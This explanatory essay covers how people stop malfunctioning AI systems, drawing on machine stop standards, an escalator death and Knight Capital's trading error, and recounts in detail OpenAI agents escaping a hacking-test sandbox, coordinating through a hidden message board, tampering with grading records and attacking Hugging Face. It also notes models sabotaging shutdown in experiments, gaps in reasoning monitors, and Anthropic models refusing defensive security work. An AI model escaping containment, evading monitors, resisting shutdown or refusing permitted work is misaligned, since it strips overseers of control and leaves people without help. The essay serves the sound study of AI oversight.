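# Human intervention to regain control of a malfunctioning AI system, and what it costs

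## What it means to regain control of an AI system

Regaining control of an AI system means interrupting or correcting it after it has begun to do something its operators did not want. People have to notice the fault, decide to act, and then stop the system, disconnect it, take it out of service or destroy it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, uses "control" to mean monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where necessary. Much of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the safety rules for factory machines, chemical plants and railways.

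A malfunction is any system behaviour that its operators did not intend or authorise, whatever the cause. It can result from a programming error, a badly worded instruction, an attacker's message or a tendency that a model acquired in training. The definition includes some behaviour that looks like obedience. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent followed instructions, but its owner had authorised none of this. Deliberate misuse is different because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, it may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

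An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a browser or an email account. Song and colleagues define an agent similarly, adding that it adapts as it works and may delegate work to other agents. An agent that gets a file name wrong may delete the file, while an ordinary chatbot that makes the same mistake only misinforms its user.

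The model at the core of an AI agent only produces output, such as a request to run a command or send a message, and conventional software around the model carries the request out. Perez concludes that people can halt this software whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or severing a connection. But a working agent usually depends on several such programs, including one that drives the model, others that connect it to its tools, and the outside services behind those tools. Whoever wants to stop the agent has to know which of them are involved.

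### The forms of intervention

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent is supposed to delete each old record once it has checked the copy, and to email customers whose details look out of date. Halfway through, an employee sees that it is deleting records without checking the copies. Her possible responses range from mild to irreversible.

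| Intervention | What it ends | What it leaves running | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting permissions | Actions that need the withdrawn permission | The rest of the task | Yes, by granting the permission again |
| Pausing | New steps in the task | Jobs already scheduled elsewhere; the agent's accounts stay open | Yes, the task resumes |
| Rollback (return to an earlier, working version) | The faulty version or the faulty changes to data | Effects outside the restored system | Only if someone saved the later version first |
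| Isolation | Contact with networks, accounts and tools | Possibly the agent's own computation, and jobs it started elsewhere | Yes, by reconnecting it |
| Withdrawal | Users' access to a model or service | The model itself, which its developer keeps | Yes, by restoring access |
| Destruction | The hardware, the vehicle or one copy of the model | Any other copy | No |

The interventions are ordered by how much useful activity they stop along with the fault and how hard that activity is to restore. The order indicates little about which intervention will work. Removing the permission to delete disrupts little, and in the example it may be enough, provided that the employee has understood the fault. If the agent is also emailing customers other people's details, removing that permission won't stop the emails. Mild interventions require a diagnosis, and in the first minutes of an incident there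 may not be one. Isolation requires less understanding of the fault but stops more useful activity. Perez makes a related distinction between soft stops, which collapse an agent's permissions or its access to tools, and hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations outright. Controls built into the computing hardware would be a further layer beneath both.

Rollback cannot undo everything a malfunctioning AI system does. Restoring last night's copy of the database brings back deleted records, but it does not recall an email. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio, and reversing completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Developers can also roll back the model itself, because they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An earlier checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the fault entered the model.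 Perez reports that many deployed agents have no rollback.

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users after a US export-control directive. Because the models still existed, it could restore access in stages, and it redeployed Fable 5 globally on 1 July. Destroying a model rules out restoring it, but destruction is hard to confirm for software. Courts and agencies can order a company to delete a model, but people can copy its weights like any other file, so the order works only if people know where all the copies are.

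### Stop categories and the safe state

Machine builders have long distinguished between several kinds of stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots explains in a manual page titled *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered so they can brake the machine in a controlled way, then removes power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

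Cutting the power at once is often not the safest of these, because a heavy machine may coast without power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* therefore warns people to stay out of the machine's working area until it has come to rest. Controlled braking can be very quick. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a manual from the robot maker ABB, gives the default for one industrial controller as category 1, in which the motors stop the robot and the power goes off after about one second.

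The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and to override every other function in every operating mode, according to the clause reproduced in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. wenglor's *Stop Category* states that category 2 must not be used when there is danger and is meant for changing the operating mode. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* requires that resetting a stop not create a new hazard. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes an emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", which supplements the primary means of making a machine safe.

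These rules rely on the idea of a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system harms neither its surroundings nor the people who depend on it. Many machines are safe when they are still and unpowered. A chemical plant may not be, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can release them. The EU's AI Act adopts the term and requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems "to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the requirement leaves "safe state" undefined.

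The standard concerns motors and their power supply, so applying its categories to an agent is an analogy, though a useful one. For the agent halfway through moving the customer records, a category 0 stop would kill its process and revoke all its credentials at once. The agent could delete nothing more, but some customers would be in the old database, some in the new one and some in neither. In a category 1 stop, the surrounding software would refuse new steps, complete or reverse the one in progress, cancel scheduled jobs, record how far the task had got and only then revoke the credentials. Category 2 corresponds to a pause that leaves the agent's accounts and working memory intact. A pause suits an employee who wants to check an instruction before letting the task continue, but not a fault that nobody understands yet, because the means of doing harm are still connected. The standard rules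 out category 2 for dangerous machines for the same reason.

The analogy with a coasting machine fails in two ways. The machine loses its energy and stops by itself, but a job that an agent scheduled for midnight will still run at midnight. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop requires closing each of them in turn.

The other difference is more serious. Braking a machine relies on motors and drives that may be working properly. Winding down an agent could easily come to rely on the model, which may be the faulty component, because the obvious method is to tell the model to finish tidily. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. He acknowledges that the trials were artificial and do not show how often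 this would happen in ordinary use, but they are enough to support his conclusion that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A category 1 stop for an agent therefore needs a wind-down procedure that engineers have written in advance and placed outside the model. Without one, operators can only stop the agent abruptly, leaving any unfinished work as it is.

### Perez's four questions and the Davis escalator

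Terms such as "kill switch" suggest that the problem is one of building a device. Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice in which the device is only one element, and he puts four questions to any stop:

- What can people technically interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects? (He calls these the technical affordances.)
- Who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection? (Interruption authority.)
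- What evidence is enough to justify a stop? (Epistemic triggers.)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it? (Epistemic standing.)

A simple case involves ordinary machinery with no AI. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. More than a dozen people passed within reach of a marked stop button, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on the Boston press. Two tried briefly to help him, but nobody pressed the button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall, and McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator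 Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes, but Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. Staff later examined the escalator, found no technical fault and put it back into service.

All four questions had good answers that morning. The button would have stopped the machine, and stopping it was generally safe. The transit authority, the MBTA, says anyone may press it in an emergency. The evidence was a man lying on the ground with his clothes in the machinery, which took no expertise to interpret. The stop failed anyway, which shows a limit of Perez's scheme. Good answers make a stop possible, but a person still has to think of the button and press it. Perez acknowledges this, and observes that some of the riders were willing to intervene but none of them reached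 for the button.

It is hard to say whether better publicity would have saved McCluskey. The MBTA later ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and the neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to note where they are as they approach. On 31 July 2026, a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station. Axios (2026) reported that a bystander hit the stop button, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) identifies the bystander as the rider just ahead of her. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and the woman's hand was injured. One rescue does not show that the campaign worked, particularly because the first accident had been in the news for months. Publicity also carries a risk. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would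 press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider.

All four answers are worse for an agent. Halting one part may leave others running, and the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the computing infrastructure can each stop only part of it. The firm that runs the system largely judges the evidence, which the system may have corrupted, and knowledge of the danger is scattered among developer, deployer and user. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account. The child can see the danger as plainly as the riders at Davis could, but has no red button to press.

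### Five conditions for a successful intervention

An intervention succeeds only if someone notices the fault and decides to act on it, and the stop comes in time, reaches the whole system and leaves a safe state behind. At Davis, a stop at any moment would have reached the whole system and left a safe state behind, but the decision to stop came too late.

Perez found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and describes failures that correspond to each condition. An assistant can drift away from its task through a series of steps that each look reasonable, so nobody notices a fault. People may also detect a fault without knowing its source. The AI platform Hugging Face, for example, halted an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. People may not decide to intervene even when the rules require it. Pilots must abandon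 an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases. An agent may also act too fast for people to stop it in time, as when it sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. A stop may miss part of the system, so that activity continues on a cloud service after people have halted it elsewhere. Finally, a stop may not be enough to restore a safe state. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants a country relies on for drinking water. Its operators halt it, but the plants still need days to return to capacity.

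## Noticing the fault and deciding to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had intended or authorised this. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, and over the next two months other staff had to decide several times whether to stop the agents, how much to stop and when to let them run again. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline accurate to the minute, so we can examine each decision in turn.

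Most of the record comes from OpenAI. It gave two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 agent transcripts to analyse. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The early warnings and the later containment fall outside that period.

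### The warnings before the breach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do, and inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Since May, agents that got stuck had been leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and the notes had grown into an improvised message board. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among those 198. The agents got out of the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software around them.

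An internal team first noticed a problem in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but no decision to stop followed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The people who had the evidence worked in a different part of the company from those who had the authority to act on it.

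The first recorded decision came on 27 June, after a security tool flagged a systematic search for open connections inside the research network. Responders traced the search to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

The responders' diagnosis was largely right, but they still judged that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. A plausible one is that scanning and intrusion look normal in a test of hacking ability, particularly while the activity seems to stay on the company's own network. The responders had also missed that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

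The activity continued for another week, until its volume brought the package service down late on 4 July. On 5 July, a Sunday, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage for analysis and revoked the agents' credentials. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* points out that the company let the run continue after the alert of 27 June and took the service offline only after it had failed. An outage is harder to overlook than an alert like that one because it stops other people's work.

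Engineers then removed a shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

The decision to restart deserves as much attention as the decision not to stop. The responders had closed the security hole they found, but the agents still tended to look for such holes when they were stuck, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand the wider implications of what it had seen. For the same reason, it is doubtful that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the breach by itself. A stop gives people time to find the cause of a fault, but the fault is likely to return if they restart before they fully understand the cause.

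Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face itself contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's staff first turned to Anthropic's models for help with the defence, but switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai because safety restrictions made Anthropic's models refuse much of the work.

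Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could have stopped them if it had known what they were doing. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### The alert of 19 July and the containment

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of a machine underneath the service and created a new administrator account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors.

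Part of the delay is easy to understand. The alert concerned accounts, and OpenAI connected it with ExploitGym only later. At 12:03, nobody would have known which run to stop, so stopping it would have meant halting a large part of the research environment because of one odd signal. It was also about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also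 found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility the next day.

The containment took ten days, and it widened as the company learned more.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or cut off |
|---|---|
| 19 July | The ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs; outbound network access from the research sandboxes; 311 message-board repositories and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created |
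| By 23 July | All known workloads of the model family involved, and access to its weights |
| 25 July | All training and use of the model that drove most of the attack, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use |

OpenAI also began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster (a group of linked machines), along with its database and storage. It moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It did not clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart automatically, which was far more cautious than its approach two weeks earlier.

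In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". The blog post's wording is the better description of 27 June. The responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had provided and using a shared service to reach other machines, and stopping would only have delayed an internal test. But it would be unfair to blame them for failing to foresee the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so the staff had no precedent to suggest how far the activity might go.

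### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the behaviour earlier. These are AI systems that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out as they work, and look for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. Before July the company ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. It now requires them for all training and evaluation involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was also monitoring every internal deployment in which models use tools.

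The August report couples the monitors to a set of rules for the people who receive the alerts:

- OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors surfacing something of concern.
- The gravest alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
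- The company is working on a mechanism that would terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

These rules shift the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the 30-minute rule, the activity pauses unless someone shows within half an hour that the alert is false. Responders no longer need to be confident that something is wrong, which is difficult so early in an incident. The planned automatic termination would also end the run if a page went unanswered, whereas at present the run continues.

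If the responders had applied the rules to the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the rules apply to alerts from the reasoning monitors, which concern a particular agent, and that day's alert came from a different tool and did not identify a run. OpenAI is building a way to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of test, which would at least let responders intervene when they know only roughly where the problem is.

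It is less clear what the rules would have changed on 27 June. The responders could truthfully have said that the activity came from a hacking test, and closed the alert. They might have called it a false positive if the alert was meant to detect harm, but it was a true positive if the alert was meant to detect agents acting outside their authorisation. OpenAI says it is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past a boundary. Such a list would probably have settled the matter, because tired responders would not have had to guess where the behaviour might lead.

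In its August rules, OpenAI instructed people to pause the work if issues were unresolved, though some press accounts, including CyberScoop's, described the pause as automatic. The company has since automated part of the process. Its post of 29 October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), describes a layered monitoring system. According to NDTV Profit's report on the post, *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, some critical alerts can now pause a workload without human action. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that a general safeguard, which would pause activity when nobody has dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, was still in development.

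Diario TI also reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping round-the-clock paging switched on for everything. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. Alerts from other work reach people during working hours, and paging is off for the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The Hugging Face attack grew out of an evaluation, and the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend. Those alerts came from conventional security monitoring, which may well page people under different rules. Still, if Diario TI's account is right, a reasoning monitor's alert about a similar evaluation on a Saturday might not reach anyone until Monday.

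The May sighting needs a different remedy, since the people who saw the problem were not the people on call. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that, under a framework the company introduced in September, any employee can flag misaligned behaviour for investigation. A flag will help stop a system only if it reaches someone with the authority to act while the system is still running.

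### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it added that when it replayed the recorded behaviour with the new monitors running, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent validation of this.

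Another reason for caution is that OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A monitor improved in this way should do well on a replay of the same incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar kind of fault. The claim also concerns only noticing the fault. A page on 9 July would have put the evidence before a person, as the alert of 27 June did, but that person would still have had to stop the run.

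A live case from September is better evidence because nobody had rehearsed it, and the whole sequence worked, from detection to a decision. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its most advanced models. The timings also come from the company, and one success doesn't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

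Monitoring of this kind relies on models writing down what they are doing, and in the Hugging Face incident they did so quite openly. Some agents tried to tamper with records of their work to deceive the automatic grader, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its monitors see. Models may not remain this open. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without writing about it. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it. The company also says that some of its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

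### When a stop is worth its cost

Every decision in this story involved weighing an uncertain danger against a fairly certain cost. A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, H the harm that a stop would avert if it is true, and C the cost of stopping. Letting the system run has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping costs C whether the alarm turns out to be true or false. On average, then, stopping is the better choice when

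p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C divided by H. If a stop costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, a probability of just over 1 per cent is enough to justify it.

H covers only the harm that stopping can still prevent, so it shrinks with time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. It also warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. On 19 July, a stop soon after noon would have kept the 956 secrets from the agents. By 17:37 the agents had read them, and stopping could prevent only any later harm.

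The rule also helps to locate the error of 27 June. The responders had good reason to think the alarm was true, so p was high, and C was the delay to an internal evaluation. Their mistake must therefore have been to think that H was very small. Concentrating on p, as people who worry about false alarms do, is not enough, because an organisation can get p right and still make a bad decision if it has no idea how much damage the system could do.

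More often the difficulty is p, which can be low even when the monitor is good. In an invented example, a company carries out 10,000 runs, one of which is harmful. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. The 9,999 harmless runs will produce about 100 false alarms, and the harmful run will produce an average of 0.9 true alarms. The probability p that any given alarm is true is therefore 0.9 divided by 100.9, or about 0.9 per cent. Stopping in response to an alarm is worthwhile only if C is less than 0.9 per cent of H.

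This result surprises people who expect a monitor with 90 per cent detection to be right about 90 per cent of the time. Harmful runs are so rare that flagging 1 per cent of the harmless runs produces far more alarms than catching 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which has the most influence.

| Assumption | True alarms expected | False alarms expected | Probability that an alarm is true |
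|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| The monitor detects every harmful run | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates reviews each alarm | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| 100 of the 10,000 runs are harmful | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Perfect detection barely changes the result. Cutting false alarms helps a lot, and adding a second check helps much more. But the second check will wrongly clear some true alarms, so the company catches 81 per cent of harmful runs instead of 90.

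OpenAI's layered system follows the same logic. Diario TI and NDTV Profit describe classifiers that need little compute and flag anything doubtful, a model that reviews what they flag, and an agent that investigates and reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records before anyone is paged. The table's 45 per cent figure depends on the two checks making mistakes independently. Two models reading the same transcript will often make the same mistake, so the network logs are probably more useful than another reading of the transcript.

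The last row of the table shows why the type of run matters. An alarm about an ordinary office task is probably false, but one about a persistent model stuck on an impossible hacking task with its safeguards off is much more credible, even if the same monitor raises it in the same words. The number of alarms is also informative. The company in the example should expect about 101 alarms in 10,000 runs, and if it gets 189, something has probably changed in the model, even though half of the alarms are still false. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar practice, in which the company tracks flags over the course of training and uses them to help decide whether to continue a run.

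All these calculations assume that someone knows how common harmful runs are. For a kind of fault that has never occurred, nobody knows, and any figure for p is a guess. The 30-minute rule has an advantage here because the responder does not have to estimate a probability, only judge whether the alarm is demonstrably false. In effect, OpenAI has decided in advance that, for the most serious alerts, H is so much larger than the loss from a pause that any remaining doubt justifies pausing.

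### The problem of false alarms

A policy of stopping at a probability of 0.9 per cent means being wrong more than 99 times out of 100. The obvious objection is that staff who answer a hundred alarms and find nothing will start to close them after a glance. This habit is reasonable from their point of view, since someone who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99 per cent of the time. But if staff dismiss half of the true alarms, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of harmful runs leads to a stop in only 45 per cent of them, and the monitor's own statistics will not show the loss.

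Checking the alarms also takes time. At half an hour each, the 101 alarms in the example would take about 50 hours of skilled work to catch at most one harmful run. Some of that work happens in the middle of the night, and the price of computing time doesn't include the strain on responders. OpenAI restricted night-time paging, accepting that some warnings would arrive late, so that people would keep taking the urgent ones seriously. This suggests that the objection matters in practice.

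The main reply is that a stop need not be expensive. The rule compares p × H with C, and C depends on the kind of stop. Suppose a harmful run would do $1 million of damage. At a probability of 0.9 per cent, a stop is worth up to about $9,000. A half-hour pause that costs $500 in idle machines would therefore be a good response to a single alarm, even though it will almost always prove unnecessary, while abandoning the run at a cost of, say, $50,000 would be a poor one. A hundred such pauses would cost $50,000, against an expected saving of $900,000.

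A pause also gives operators time to gather information. If the review during that half hour raises the probability from 0.9 to 45 per cent, as the second check does in the table, abandoning the run becomes worthwhile at any cost up to about $450,000. If the alarm proves false, the run resumes where it left off. Operators can therefore pause at low cost on weak evidence, then wait for better evidence before deciding whether to abandon the run, which costs far more. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, but the run continues during the half hour of checking and pauses only if doubt remains. Pausing before checking would be safer, and the example suggests that it would often be worth the $500. OpenAI says that some critical alerts now pause a workload during the investigation, which indicates that it is moving in that direction.

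It is a good reply for internal evaluations, where an idle half hour inconveniences almost nobody. It is weaker where a pause interrupts something other people depend on, or where the system cannot resume from the same point. A pause also leaves an agent's accounts open, so on 19 July it would not have closed the administrator accounts the agents had already created.

Automatic pauses only partly answer the objection about inattentive staff. The run stops even if everyone ignores the alarm, but someone still has to restart it, and a person who has restarted a hundred harmless runs may restart the next one as thoughtlessly as others dismiss alarms. A rule that demands proof before a run continues therefore also needs to require a named person to establish what caused the alarm before the run restarts. In July, OpenAI's cyber evaluations were running again two days after responders found that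 someone had taken over the package service, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

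## Stopping in time

The harm that a stop can still prevent shrinks while people work out what to do, as it did at OpenAI on 19 July. How much is left depends on how long people take and how fast the system does damage. The time an intervention takes has three parts:

T = detection + diagnosis + action

Detection ends when someone notices that something is wrong, diagnosis when they know enough to choose a response, and action when the system has stopped. Let T be the total time from the start of the malfunction until the system stops. If damage accrues at a steady rate r, the loss is r × T, up to a ceiling L, which is everything the system can destroy. Once T exceeds L / r, stopping the system no longer prevents any loss.

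Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting 50 records a second from a table of 30,000, which will be empty after ten minutes. People who stop the agent after five minutes save half the records, but those who need eleven minutes save none, however good their judgement. Halving the deletion rate saves as many records as halving the response time, and slowing the agent is often easier than getting people to respond faster.

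### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented example involves trading software with no AI in it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

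The router was a program that split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It ran on eight servers. In late July Knight installed new code on them, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked his work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on, so flagged orders ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled, because Knight had moved the counter for shares already traded in 2005 and had never retested Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

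Knight had a chance to catch the error before it cost any money. Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the problem soon after the damage began. When the market opened, they saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. Finding the cause took much longer. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from. The main monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. The technology team searched for the fault in the live system while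 it kept trading.

One attempted repair made matters worse. Engineers reasonably suspected the latest change, but they tested the idea while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored an earlier version that contained Power Peg, so the fault spread to all eight servers.

Faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes, so Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Nobody could have seen that figure at the time, because Knight realised the loss afterwards on the positions it had been left with. Still, the average gives an idea of what the time spent on diagnosis cost. If staff had disconnected the router five minutes after the opening, without knowing what was wrong, the loss at that rate would have been about $50 million.

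Disconnecting the router would also have cost money. It handled 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares, and the orders it was processing correctly would have had to wait or go elsewhere. But it is hard to believe that this would have cost anything like $10 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technologists should disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they looked for the bug instead.

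### What an automatic limit would have changed

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. It requires a broker with direct access to the exchanges to have controls designed to keep two kinds of order out of the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a credit or capital limit fixed in advance
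- erroneous orders, such as those with an unreasonable price or size and those that look like duplicates

The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The controls must act on an order before it reaches the exchange. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had gone through, and it could not block anything.

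Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to any automatic control. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of stock and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion, for a total of $6.65 billion, or an average of $148 million a minute. The table estimates the effect of a connected limit, assuming that the position grew evenly and the loss was proportional to it.

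| Limit on the unwanted position | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, Knight's own figure for the account | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | Nearly 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The position will not have grown evenly. The account also held other positions, so a $2 million cut-off might have tripped on ordinary days. But even a $1 billion limit, 500 times Knight's own, would have avoided about 85 per cent of the loss.

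A simpler check might have worked even better. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. On 1 August, 212 orders went in and millions came out. A computer could have detected that mismatch within seconds, without anyone knowing about Power Peg. A preset limit saves so much time because it can stop the system before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

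Knight knew how to build such a control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. In its reviews, the firm never considered that the router might malfunction. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data in the live market. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

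### Stopping an agent by message

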